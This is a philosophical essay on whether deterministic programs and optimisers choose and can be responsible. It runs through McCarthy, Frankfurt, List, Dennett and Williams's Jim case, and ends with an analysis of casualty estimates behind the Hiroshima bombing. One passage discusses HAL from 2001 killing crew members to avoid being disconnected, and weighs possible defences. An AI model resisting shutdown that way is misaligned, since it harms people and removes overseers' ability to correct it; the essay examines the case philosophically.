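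A chess program passes this test, since it would have taken the bishop if the queen had been safe. But a thermostat passes a similar one, because it would have turned the heating on if the room had been colder. Hobart was writing about people, who have wishes, so he did not need to separate choosing from reacting.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, credits a chess program with a little free will and a car with none, because the program considers alternatives (McCarthy 2000). He also gives "can" a meaning that fits a fully determined machine. On his definition, part of a system can bring about a result if some outputs from it would do so, even if its own rule will never produce those outputs. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds every number it receives, and the sender's rule makes it send a 2 first. The counter goes straight to 2 and never shows 1. McCarthy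 would say that the sender won't bring the counter to 1 but can, because sending a 1 first would do it.

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits choosing into two stages. The agent first works out its possible actions and their results, then does the one whose result it prefers. His example is greedy John, who will have $2 million if he does one thing and $1 million if he does another. These results alone are not enough to infer which he will do, but if John also prefers more money and does what he prefers, it follows that he will choose the $2 million. John treats both futures as possible in the first stage, though his preference determines which one happens.

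On this account, two programs can play identical moves although only one chooses. Ken Thompson built programs that play endgames with five or fewer pieces by looking up the best move in a table, and McCarthy denies that these programs have free will. A person or an animal may also react without comparing anything, and McCarthy suggests an experiment that could tell the difference in apes. An ape pulls a lever left or right, and a prize bounces off six baffles before it falls to the ape or to a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 ways. If an ape that had practised on 32 of these settings could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting where the prize would go.

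By McCarthy's standard, a dam keeper who opens the gates when the water reaches a red mark does not exercise free will, though the engineers who compared the risks and placed the mark did. McCarthy accepts that much human action is like the keeper's, because practice replaces comparison with habit. His standard is too narrow to serve as a test of responsibility, because most people would blame a driver who runs someone over while speeding out of habit, even though the driver compared nothing at that moment.

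Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, used a similar analysis in a series of blog posts in 2008 to explain why people feel free. Any search for the best option has to mark some options as reachable before it picks one. He thinks that people express this mark with the word "could" and mistake it for a sign that the laws of physics leave their choice open. In his view, choosing means considering the options and taking the best. People still make their own decisions in a world governed by physics, because their weighing of the options is part of the physical process that determines what happens. Like Hobart, he holds that control requires some determinism.

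### When a person can do only one thing

Some people are in much the same position as the program because their reasons are so clear. At the Diet of Worms in 1521, Martin Luther refused to renounce his writings against the Church and is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Harry Frankfurt used the case in 1982 to illustrate what he called volitional necessity. Luther could not bring himself to recant, but unlike an addict struggling against a craving, he cared about what held him back and had no wish to be free of it.

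Susan Wolf made a related point in "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980). When someone says "I cannot tell a lie", we do not take this as a reason to withhold praise for their honesty. She concluded that a person can deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons even if they could not have done anything else, but deserves blame only if they could have done the right thing.

If a fixed output ruled out deciding, neither Luther nor the rescuer at the shallow pond would have decided anything. This is a serious problem for anyone who says a program merely computes, rather than decides, because its rule and inputs allow only one output.

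One way to avoid the problem is to deny that Luther's choice was fixed. List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. But if "could" is used in this sense, Luther had an alternative even though his values settled which option he would take, and a program whose scoring rule settles its move would also have one.

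An important difference between Luther and Deep Blue is the kinds of reason each could respond to, and it would remain even if both were fully determined. Luther had reached his views through study and argument, and a good enough argument might have changed them, but no argument could have changed how Deep Blue scored a bishop. Responding to reasons is also central to Wolf's account, in which an honest person deserves praise because they appreciate the reasons for telling the truth.

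### Deliberating and predicting

A choice may look different to the agent making it than to an observer. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, argued that an agent cannot predict its own choice while deliberating about it. If the dam keeper is already certain that he will open the gates, he cannot treat keeping them shut as an option, so he has nothing to compare. To deliberate, he must treat each option as one he might take.

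Levi went further and denied that a deliberating agent can assign any probability to its own options. One argument for this is that bets cannot measure such probabilities. People often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds that person would accept in a bet on it. But if someone offers the keeper a bet that he will open the gates, he can win it by opening them. Whether he accepts will depend on how the winnings compare with what is at stake in the flood, so his answer does not reveal how likely he thinks he is to open them. In 2002, Wlodek Rabinowicz examined such arguments and suggested that people may be able to predict their own choices while deliberating. A smoker deciding whether to accept a cigarette may well think that she will probably give in, and still go on deliberating.

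Levi's weaker claim, that an agent cannot already be certain of its choice, fits a chess program quite well. McCarthy points out that a program reasoning about what to do has not yet computed its output, so it can sensibly treat as possible whatever its outputs could achieve. Someone could run a copy on a faster machine and learn the move first, but if the original then played whatever the copy had found, the copy would have compared the moves, not the original. The program does predict its own later moves, since it assumes that it will choose the highest-scoring move on each turn. Only its present move is open in the calculation, as Levi's view requires.

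It is less clear whether this gives the program a standpoint. A person who hears a forecast of their own choice can set it aside and go on thinking, whereas a chess program has no such forecast. McCarthy distinguishes having choices from being conscious of them, and says that chess programs are not conscious of theirs. But Levi's argument is about what an agent can consistently assume while it compares options, which does not seem to require consciousness. If that is right, the program has the part of the deliberator's standpoint that matters for Levi's argument, though it may not experience deliberating at all.

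### The incompatibilist answer

Incompatibilists can accept most of this and still deny that the program is responsible. C. A. Campbell, a Scottish philosopher, argued in *Has the Self “Free Will”?* that we try to praise or blame people only for what originates wholly with them. His evidence is that we make allowances for a bad heredity or a bad environment. With a chess program we would have to make allowances for everything, since other people supplied both its code and its data. But we may make allowances more out of fairness, as Watson's account of sanctions suggests, than because of where the act originated.

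Robert Kane developed the demand for authorship in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). Kane holds that if my character was a sufficient cause of what I did, I am ultimately responsible for it only if I am partly responsible for my character. Being responsible for my character requires earlier acts, and the regress ends only if some of them had no sufficient cause. He calls these self-forming actions. His best-known example is a businesswoman who is on her way to an important meeting when she sees an assault. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting, and nothing determines which effort will succeed. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

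This answers Hobart well, because his comparison with runaway legs does not fit the businesswoman. It also lets Kane say that Luther was responsible at Worms, provided that earlier struggles of this kind had made him a man who could not recant. Deep Blue had no such history. Kane's critics reply that what the businesswoman does is a matter of luck. Two women could have exactly the same past and thoughts up to the last moment, and if one stops and the other walks on, nothing about either of them explains the difference.

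Derk Pereboom's argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) fits an optimiser even more closely. In each of its four stories, Professor Plum kills Ms White after weighing his reasons selfishly. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. His selfishness comes from a strict upbringing in the third and from ordinary deterministic causes in the fourth. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first story, and that no difference between one story and the next is large enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth story either.

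A program that kills because of its utility function is much like the version of Pereboom's Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life. But Pereboom denies that anyone, human beings included, has the free will needed to deserve blame, though he allows that we can still protest against wrongdoing and protect ourselves from wrongdoers. Compatibilists can reverse his argument, as Michael McKenna does, by starting from the ordinary Plum and arguing that the manipulated ones may be responsible too.

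The preprint *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), which is mainly about the theory of computation, turns the incompatibilist demand into a definition. An agent is the ultimate source of an act only if its complete inner state and the mechanisms that govern it were not already enough to produce the act. By this definition, a deterministic program is never the ultimate source of its moves. But neither the definition nor Pereboom's stories show that such a program does not decide. Plum decides to kill White in every story, and the dispute is about whether he deserves blame.

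### Recent arguments about AI systems

List says that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, it has alternative possibilities, and its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He says we should believe that a system meets these conditions when viewing it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than not viewing it that way.

List thinks a deterministic program can still have options, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of a computer's circuits may allow only one next state. But a description of its beliefs and goals fits many different circuit states, which may lead to different actions, so at that level more than one action is possible. This reply is harder to apply to an optimiser, because a description of its beliefs and goals contains its probabilities and utility function, and these already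 fix which option it will take unless there is a tie. List can answer that a predictable choice can still be a choice. His friends know that he always orders a non-alcoholic drink, but the choice is still up to him. This sounds right, but it relies on his having options before his preferences decide between them, much as John does in the first stage of McCarthy's account.

List and McCarthy disagree about whether chess programs have free will. List denies that a simple chess computer does, because we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a machine that turns each position into the next by a fixed function. He concedes in a footnote that if we need the program's goals to specify that function, our description may still involve choice. We would need the goals for a program like Deep Blue, because chess has far too many positions for us to write out the function case by case. Kasparov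 had to think about what Deep Blue was trying to do, as he would with a human opponent. So by List's own test, Deep Blue has a better claim to free will than his example suggests.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, applied the same three conditions in 2025 to agents that run on large language models. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, his two cases were Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. In a passage that The Debrief quotes, he writes that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain both is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. Voyager is the better evidence, since an author can give an imaginary drone any behaviour that suits the argument. List is more cautious and does not claim that any current system has free will.

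In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models lack free will. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the system usually draws one at random. Keshet says this is no more a choice than any other random draw. Some systems generate several answers and pick the one with the highest score, but he denies that this is deliberation, because the system does not recognise reasons as reasons. The same objection would apply to Deep Blue, which also picked the move with the highest score.

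Keshet's argument rests on intrinsic intentionality rather than determinism. He requires that a system's states be about something for the system itself. When I see a dog in the yard, my thought is about the dog for me, while a thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer because they work by statistical patterns in text. That is a weak inference on its own. A complete description of a brain in terms of cells and signals would not include reasons either, and List uses this to argue that a low-level description cannot rule out agency at a higher level. To settle the matter, Keshet would need a test for whether a state means something to the system that has it.

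Other critics think List has left out consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study by Shepherd, who found that people ascribe free will to robots only if they think the robots are conscious. List could accept this as evidence about how people use the idea of free will and still hold that a system can choose without experiencing anything, since experience is not among his conditions.

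### Why nobody could blame Deep Blue

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a forbidden act. Dennett quotes a definition on which a guilty mind may consist in a purpose, a belief or negligence. A guilty mind does not require emotion, since a cold-blooded murderer is as guilty as any other. Deep Blue has very simple purposes and beliefs, but it can use them only to play chess. Dennett says that cheating is "literally unthinkable" for it, and nothing it can do on a chessboard is morally wrong.

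Dennett points out that a human grandmaster, unlike Deep Blue, might have good reason to lose a game on purpose, to save a life or keep a promise, and that we might blame one who insisted on winning. Before anyone could blame Deep Blue in the same way, it would need a great deal of information about the world outside chess and some understanding of what can happen to people in it. Dennett requires only a small amount of this understanding, because we also blame people who have very little empathy.

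Dennett adds that a morally responsible agent must be able to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue does monitor its search to some extent, for instance by not exploring the same line twice, but its programmers built that policy in. It cannot notice that it values bishops too highly, or question how much it should value them. Dennett thinks that giving it that ability would be a far bigger job than writing the chess program, and would turn it into a radically different sort of agent.

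HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is that sort of agent. It recognises new situations, talks about its own suspicions and may lie about its enthusiasm for the mission. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, it kills one of them and three hibernating crew members. Dennett takes HAL's possible guilt seriously enough to look for a defence. HAL might have been insane, or its training might have left it unable to respond to reasons. In the published essay, Dennett also considers self-defence, since HAL may not have known that the crew could reverse the disconnection. A lawyer might offer the same defences for a human killer, and they make sense only because HAL could otherwise be guilty.

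McCarthy and List reach similar conclusions about responsibility, although they disagree about chess computers and free will. McCarthy says praise and blame require more structure than his simple theory contains, and List says a responsible agent must be capable of moral thought. Suppose a kidnapper had threatened during the 1996 match to kill a hostage unless Kasparov won. Deep Blue would have kept comparing moves and playing the highest-scoring ones. It would have chosen those moves in Hobart's or McCarthy's sense, and the hostage might have died if it won. But it had no information about the hostage and could not have understood why a life mattered more than a game. The kidnapper would be to blame, and perhaps so would anyone at IBM who knew of the threat and left the program running.

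## Jim and the twenty captives

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man, Jim, who fully understands a threat to kill hostages, as Deep Blue could not. Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he wanders into a town square where soldiers have tied twenty captives against a wall. The captain explains that they are a random group of local people, and that his soldier Pedro is about to shoot them all to discourage protests against the government. He offers Jim, as an honoured visitor, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

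The case comes from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that judges results by people's happiness or welfare. Williams says a utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot and would find the answer obvious. He thinks the answer is probably right, but denies that it is obvious or that anyone can find it just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

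An agent who counts each death it causes as *k* deaths scores shooting at −k and refusing at −20, so it shoots if k is below 20. Even the dam keeper with k = 10, who would not flood the village, would shoot. The limit is lower if the captain may be lying. Suppose he keeps his word with probability *q* and otherwise has Pedro kill the other nineteen. Shooting then scores −k − 19(1 − q), which is better than −20 only if k is below 1 + 19q. With k = 10, Jim should shoot only if he puts q above about 47%. With k = 1, he should shoot if there is any chance that the captain will keep his word, because the captive he shoots would die in any case.

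Williams pairs Jim with George, a chemist who has small children and badly needs work. George opposes chemical and biological warfare, but an older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches it. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thinks that a utilitarian must tell George to take the job, and that the utilitarian is wrong in this case.

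### Negative responsibility

According to Williams, utilitarians reach both answers because they accept negative responsibility, the view that if people are responsible for anything, they are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. He derives it from the consequentialist's concern with what the world contains. If Jim refuses, the world will contain twenty deaths when it could have contained one, and for the consequentialist it makes no further difference who fires the shots.

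Williams also describes negative responsibility as impartiality taken to an extreme. In many moral theories, it cannot matter in itself whether a benefit goes to me or to someone else. Negative responsibility extends this impartiality to the people who produce benefits and harms, so it cannot matter in itself whether Jim or Pedro does the killing.

Williams uses "responsible" here in a modest sense, to describe what an agent must consider when deciding. Jim must count the deaths he could prevent just as he would count a death he would cause. Whether anyone may blame him afterwards is a separate question, though the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths.

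Williams objects to negative responsibility by pointing to Pedro's part in the deaths, rather than by insisting that killing is worse than letting die. He agrees that the latter distinction matters, but thinks it is too unclear to settle a case this hard, and Jim could hardly say that the deaths were none of his business. The massacre would result from Jim's refusal in the weak sense that it would not have happened if he had agreed. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and if the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying.

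Negative responsibility does not excuse the captain, because several people can be fully responsible for the same deaths, as Thompson held about government officials. But if responsibility depends only on how many deaths an agent could have prevented, Jim is almost as responsible as the captain, since Jim could save nineteen people and the captain could save twenty. Most people would find that absurd, and to avoid it a utilitarian needs a separate account of blame.

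### The agent as a channel

Pomona College's lecture notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) point out that Williams puts more emphasis on a related charge, that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. He means integrity literally, as the wholeness of a person whose acts come from their own convictions.

Williams starts from the utilitarian aim of making people happy. People become happy largely by caring about things other than the general happiness. Williams calls some of these concerns commitments, such as devotion to a person or a cause, or a hatred of injustice, and a man may have built his life around one. When he decides as a utilitarian, however, he must treat his commitment as one source of satisfaction among everybody's. If other people's plans turn the sum against it, he has to give it up, since he has already counted the satisfaction it brings him. Williams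 says this makes him a channel between everyone's projects, including his own, and the best decision.

Jim's horror at killing gives a utilitarian little reason against shooting, since one man's distress weighs very little against nineteen lives. Williams argues that a consistent utilitarian should not count the horror at all, because if shooting is right, the horror rests on a mistake by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who counted such feelings would also have to count a prejudiced majority's discomfort at the mere presence of a harmless minority, and might have to expel the minority if the discomfort were great enough. To Jim, the horror is also more than an unpleasant experience, because it expresses his belief that killing the captive would be wrong.

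Williams's charges seem to conflict, but both come from negative responsibility. An optimiser that accepts negative responsibility must answer for far more than other agents, yet if it is only a channel, its acts are hardly its own. In Watson's terms, it has a great deal of accountability and very little attributability. Negative responsibility leads to both charges because, if Jim must answer for every result, every result must help to determine what he does, including those that depend on Pedro's plans. Williams himself says that the power of other people's projects over a utilitarian's decisions is an aspect of the utilitarian's unlimited responsibility.

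Someone who knows that Jim minimises deaths can get him to shoot a bystander by threatening to kill two other people if he refuses. Williams warns that an opponent who knows he is dealing with a utilitarian will escalate, because the utilitarian must always take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome.

Even so, the optimiser has its own project, which is to bring about the best result. If Jim holds this as a conviction, his shot expresses what he stands for, whatever the captain intended. An emergency doctor does nearly everything in response to other people's injuries, and her work is still her own. Williams could reply that her vocation rules out some acts, such as poisoning one patient to stop a visitor from killing two others, whereas the aim of producing the best result rules out nothing in advance. This difference is important, but it shows only that a utilitarian's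 commitment is unusually easy to exploit, and he may still hold it as deeply as the doctor holds hers.

### Taylor's weigher and Frankfurt's wanton

An act is the optimiser's own only if the aim behind it belongs to the optimiser in some sense beyond moving it to act. Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) reprints two influential essays by Charles Taylor and Harry Frankfurt on what this requires.

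Taylor's essay "Responsibility for Self" (1976) describes a simple weigher, who compares how much he wants various things. He might be hungry but put off lunch so that he can swim first. He delays eating only because he cannot do both at once. A strong evaluator also judges whether his desires are worth having, and calls them noble or base, courageous or cowardly. He may badly want to run away from a danger, but he rejects running away because it is cowardly, even if it would not keep him from anything else he wants.

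The same person can approach a problem as a strong evaluator or as a simple weigher. Someone who overeats may think it degrading and long to be a person whose appetites do not rule him. Or he may think it a bad choice because the cake will ruin his health and stop him enjoying other things. Taylor says the difference need not involve calculation, so a strong evaluator can also calculate. As a simple weigher, Jim would compare his reluctance to kill with his wish that the captives should live. As a strong evaluator, he might still shoot, but he could also think that it would be cowardly to let nineteen people die to keep his hands clean, or that killing a helpless man is vile even when it is right.

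Taylor calls the complete utilitarian "an impossibly shallow character". He suspects few people are like that, because even committed utilitarians may admire a life of clear-sighted calculation as higher than one of self-indulgent illusion. *Human agents as strong evaluators* sets out his stronger claim that humans cannot avoid strong evaluation, and that anyone wholly without it would be in a pathological state. If that is right, no healthy adult is a pure weigher, though a machine could be one.

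Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) is about whether an agent cares which of its desires moves it to act. People have desires about their desires. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He calls an agent that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He gives the example of two addicts who cannot resist a drug. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. The other is a wanton, who takes the drug because his desire for it is the strongest and has no view about whether it should be.

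A wanton may be highly intelligent. Frankfurt says it can deliberate about how to get what it wants, so an optimiser could calculate expected values perfectly and still be a wanton. In his view, people exercise free will when they bring their will into line with their second-order volitions. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, the wanton's will is not free because it has no second-order volitions for its will to match. But Frankfurt does not make free will a condition of moral responsibility. He thinks an addict who is glad of his addiction may be responsible for taking the drug, even though he could not have stopped himself.

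An agent can pass Frankfurt's test but fail Taylor's. Suppose the overeater wants to lose his craving only because he would enjoy life more without it. He has a second-order volition, so he is not a wanton, but he is still only weighing satisfactions.

### An optimiser that endorses its own aims

An optimiser might examine its utility function and approve of it. It would then not be a wanton on a literal reading of Frankfurt's definition, because it would want to be moved by the desires that do move it. But the value of this approval depends on how the optimiser reached it.

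The obvious way for an optimiser to assess a utility function is to calculate the expected value of having it, using the function it has now. Suppose one agent counts only deaths, while another treats a broken promise as being as bad as three deaths, and each has made a promise that it can keep only if two people die. The agent that counts only deaths will break its promise, since acting on the other function would lead to two more deaths and achieve nothing it values. The agent that values promises will keep its promise, since breaking it would save two lives but add a breach as bad as three deaths. Each agent therefore endorses the function it already has. The captain would also endorse his own, even if it counted only how frightened the townspeople were.

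An optimiser can reject its own function because of the side effects of having it. An agent with k = 1 might calculate that people will stop threatening it once they know it won't give in, and so train itself to refuse offers like the captain's. It would have changed its function to serve its old aim, without asking whether that aim was worthy.

An objection Watson makes to Frankfurt applies to such an agent. He argues that second-order desires are only more desires, with no special authority unless the agent identifies with them too, so an agent may be a wanton about its second-order desires. He also asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might have effective second-order volitions. A programmer could similarly install both a utility function and approval of it.

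Taylor's test is harder for the optimiser to pass, because a strong evaluator needs a standard for judging desires other than how strongly he has them. A person could pass it if he adopted k = 1 because he thought it unjust to save fewer people in order to keep his own hands clean, and was ready to give it up if a better argument persuaded him. He would have examined his aim in a way that could have led him to reject it, so neither Taylor's description nor Frankfurt's would fit him.

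Watson himself thinks people are free agents to the extent that their values and motives agree. Appetite and passion often move them to do what they judge they should not. God, as traditionally conceived, has no such conflict, because his judgement is his only source of motivation. Animals, as people usually think of them, don't have it either, because they have appetites and perhaps passions but make no judgements of value. A pure optimiser also lacks this conflict, since it always acts on its utility function. Whether it is more like God or an animal depends on whether that function expresses judgements about what is worth doing or only records what the agent pursues, and the numbers could be the same either way.

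### Blame as an act with effects

Smart approaches responsibility by asking what blame achieves. Following the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, he distinguishes the usefulness of an act from the usefulness of praising or blaming it. Suppose that in 1938 a man near Berchtesgaden jumps into a river to save someone from drowning, and finds that he has rescued Hitler. In Smart's terms he has done the wrong thing, because the results are terrible. But others should praise him and perhaps give him a medal, because the desire to save lives usually does good.

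Smart uses the same distinction to answer an objection from the philosopher A. N. Prior. In the nursery rhyme, a battle and then a kingdom are lost because a horseshoe lacked a nail, and Prior thought it hard to place the responsibility on the blacksmith. Smart agrees that blaming the blacksmith much would be useless. He had no reason to think that the kingdom depended on one nail, and blame might make him so neurotic that he shod even more horses badly. Smart calls the notion of "the responsibility" metaphysical nonsense and would ask instead whom it would be useful to blame. If a general had lost the battle by getting drunk, it would be useful to blame him a great deal.

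This makes negative responsibility much easier to bear. If Jim refuses, a utilitarian will say that he acted wrongly, but may see little point in blaming him, because hardly anyone faces such a choice and a strong aversion to killing usually saves lives. Blaming the captain might deter other officers, so a utilitarian can blame him far more than Jim, even though each could have saved almost the same number of people. Smart's view requires only that people would have acted differently if they had chosen to, not the kind of free will that incompatibilists demand.

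Smart does not explain desert, the idea that wrongdoers merit blame for what they did, whatever the blame achieves. If the captain were dying alone on an island and blaming him could do no good, Smart would see no reason to blame him. If blaming an innocent soldier would prevent more massacres than blaming the captain, Smart would have a reason to blame the soldier. He can reply that false accusations usually do harm in the long run, but then the soldier's innocence matters only because of its effects. He also thinks that calling someone wicked often half-superstitiously suggests a yellow stain on the person's soul. If so, people should perhaps give up the idea of desert, but then they would have to give it up for the captain as well as for Jim.

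Williams replies that utilitarians who blame people in Smart's way would have to hide their reasons, because blame tends to fail when people think it unfair, and people cannot decide whether it is fair by asking whether it will work. Williams also doubts that someone who accepted Smart's theory could blame himself, since he would know what he was doing. In Strawson's terms, Smart's utilitarian takes an objective attitude towards everyone, because he asks how to influence people and never whether resentment towards them is fitting.

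### Commitments that pass a test

Peter Railton answers the charge about integrity in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He describes John, who explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that people should help others when they are in an especially good position to do so, and that he knows her needs best. Anne might well find this hurtful. Juan says he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. Railton thinks Juan can be a consequentialist too, because consequentialism is a test of whether acts are right, and Juan need not use that test to decide what to do.

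*The Alienation Objection* describes Railton's sophisticated consequentialist as someone committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life but not especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. He can act out of love or loyalty, as long as he would live differently if his attachments were incompatible with such a life. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. The player learns to love tennis for its own sake and wins more often. His love of the game is genuine, even though he would have stopped trying to develop it if his play had not improved.

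In the same way, George might keep his opposition to chemical weapons because chemists who oppose them generally do more good. He could then refuse the job without working out what his rival would do in the laboratory. Railton adds that Williams overlooks a benefit of questioning one's deepest projects. People often form these projects young, under the influence of family or class, and lose some of their autonomy if they never examine them.

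Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that the problem lies in the conditions that govern a consequentialist's relationships as well as in his motives. If Juan would leave Linda whenever staying with her was no longer for the best, his devotion may differ from ordinary love, even if he never thinks about leaving. Railton had argued that a commitment can be conditional without being expendable. Many people who love their spouses would still end a marriage that made both partners miserable. But they would leave because something had gone wrong between them, whereas Juan might have to leave because strangers needed him more. Railton concedes in a footnote that it probably matters what a commitment depends on.

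*The Alienation Objection* sets out another reply, that a utilitarian's motives can include concern for particular people. On this view, Jim could shoot because he cares about each of the nineteen captives he will save. It would be hard to call him a mere channel, since the concern that moved him would be his own.

Railton's account still leaves it unclear what Jim deserves. Suppose Jim has trained himself never to kill because people with that trait nearly always do more good. In the square he cannot bring himself to fire, and Pedro shoots all twenty captives. Derek Parfit called cases like this blameless wrongdoing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), because the act is wrong by the consequentialist test but comes from motives the agent was right to acquire. Jim's earlier decision to become such a person gives no grounds for blame either, since it had the highest expected value. But this defence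 of his character does not by itself answer the relatives of the dead, who may think he deserves blame for refusing.

If Jim shoots, the widow of the man he kills may agree that he did the right thing and still resent him. Smart could tell her whether her resentment is useful, and Railton could tell her whether Jim's character is a good one to have, but neither has answered a question she may care about, which is whether Jim deserves her resentment.

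## Truman's atomic bomb order and the choice of a threshold

In August 1945, American planes dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and then Nagasaki, and Japan offered to surrender on the 10th. People who defend the bombings usually argue that killing some people saved many more, as a utilitarian would argue about Jim. But Jim knew how many captives would die if he refused, while President Harry Truman had only estimates. Truman's government had also chosen the surrender terms it would accept, whereas Jim had no say in the captain's offer.

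### The numbers behind the defence

Henry Stimson, Truman's secretary of war, gave the best-known defence of the bombing in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947). He wrote that an invasion of Japan might have caused "over a million casualties, to American forces alone", and that he expected enemy casualties to be much larger. He put the Japanese deaths from the bombs at over a hundred thousand and called the bombing "our least abhorrent choice". Later estimates of the deaths in the two cities by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to about 210,000.

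Military casualties include the wounded and missing, so a million casualties means far fewer than a million deaths. The planners' estimates in mid-June 1945 were also much lower than a million casualties. The Joint War Plans Committee's *Details of the Campaign Against Japan* (1945), a draft memorandum for Truman, estimated that landings in southern Kyushu and then near Tokyo would cause 193,500 casualties, including 40,000 killed. It estimated 132,500 casualties for a campaign confined to Kyushu and 220,000 for one with three landings. The committee called these figures an "educated guess".

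Truman may never have seen them. On 18 June he met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to discuss the invasion. According to McFarland's *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* (1945), General George Marshall read out a digest of a memorandum in which the chiefs considered it wrong to estimate casualties in numbers. However, they expected casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu to be no higher than in the campaign for Luzon in the Philippines, where there were 31,000. Admiral William Leahy suggested applying the 35% casualty rate from the battle of Okinawa. For the 766,700 troops in the plan, that comes to about 268,000 casualties, though the minutes don't give this figure. According to an editor's note, the full memorandum apparently never reached Truman.

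Some people gave Truman higher figures. History News Network describes a memorandum in which Herbert Hoover, a former president, warned him that an invasion could kill 500,000 to 1,000,000 Americans. Marshall's staff thought even the lower figure far too high. Stimson's figure was about five times the planners' main estimate, though he did not invent the idea of enormous losses. In a separate article, History News Network says that the administration commissioned Stimson's essay to quell public doubts about the bombing, and that McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it.

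The choice of figures can change the verdict. Suppose that the bombs killed 200,000 people and were certain to end the war, and the only alternative was an invasion. Suppose also that two Japanese soldiers would have died for every American casualty, roughly the ratio of Japanese killed or captured to American casualties on Okinawa. The table shows how many deaths the bombs would have prevented, and the exchange ratio *k* below which an agent would approve of using them. The calculation for Stimson's figure assumes that the same share of casualties would die as in the planners' estimate.

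| Deaths counted in the invasion | With the planners' 193,500 casualties | With Stimson's 1,000,000 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| American only | 40,000 (k below 0.2) | 207,000 (k just above 1) |
| American and Japanese | 427,000 (k about 2.1) | 2,207,000 (k about 11) |

An agent that trades deaths one for one approves of the bombing in every case but the first, and an agent with k = 10 approves only in the last. Counting Japanese deaths in the invasion multiplies the total by more than ten, while moving from the planners' estimate to Stimson's multiplies it by about five. Deciding whose deaths to count is a choice of weights, like McNaughton's. Stimson wrote that the shock of the bomb would save many times more lives, including Japanese lives, than it took. He also wrote that his chief purpose was to win with as few deaths as possible among his own soldiers.

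The table leaves out the people who would have died elsewhere in Asia, or in further air raids on Japan, if the war had gone on. Counting them would strengthen the case for the bomb, but the table also leaves out other ways of ending the war, which would weaken it. At the June meeting, Leahy said he feared that insisting on unconditional surrender would make the Japanese desperate and increase American losses. Truman answered that he did not feel he could do anything at that time to change public opinion about it. In July Stimson advised telling Japan that it might keep its emperor's dynasty, but the Allies' final warning did not mention the emperor. *Four Days in May* therefore questions Stimson's later claim that he had faced a stark choice between an invasion and the bomb. If a softer offer had an even chance of ending the war without an invasion, the 427,000 expected deaths would fall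 to about 213,500, barely more than the bombs caused.

### Whether Truman decided

The National Security Archive lists as a disputed question whether Truman made a decision "in a robust sense" or inherited one. There is some evidence that he inherited it. Stimson wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard any responsible member of the government suggest that the country should not use atomic energy in war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, said that as far as he was concerned, Truman's decision "was one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans".

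That remark comes from Groves's memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption...* (2025), a blog post, reprints it with the surrounding passages. Shortly before the remark, Groves says that only one man can make such decisions and that the burden fell on Truman. When Freed (1963) quoted the remark to him in an interview for a television documentary, Groves said that only the president could have made the decision, and that a "no" from Truman would have ended the matter. So Groves thought Truman had decided to let a plan go ahead.

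Under the definition used here, a person who could stop a plan but lets it go ahead has decided, because others can ask him why he did not stop it. Officials did change this plan. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto, partly because it was large enough to show the full extent of the damage. Stimson struck it off the list because it was the ancient capital and a centre of Japanese culture, and he refused every time Groves asked him to reconsider. Truman agreed with Stimson.

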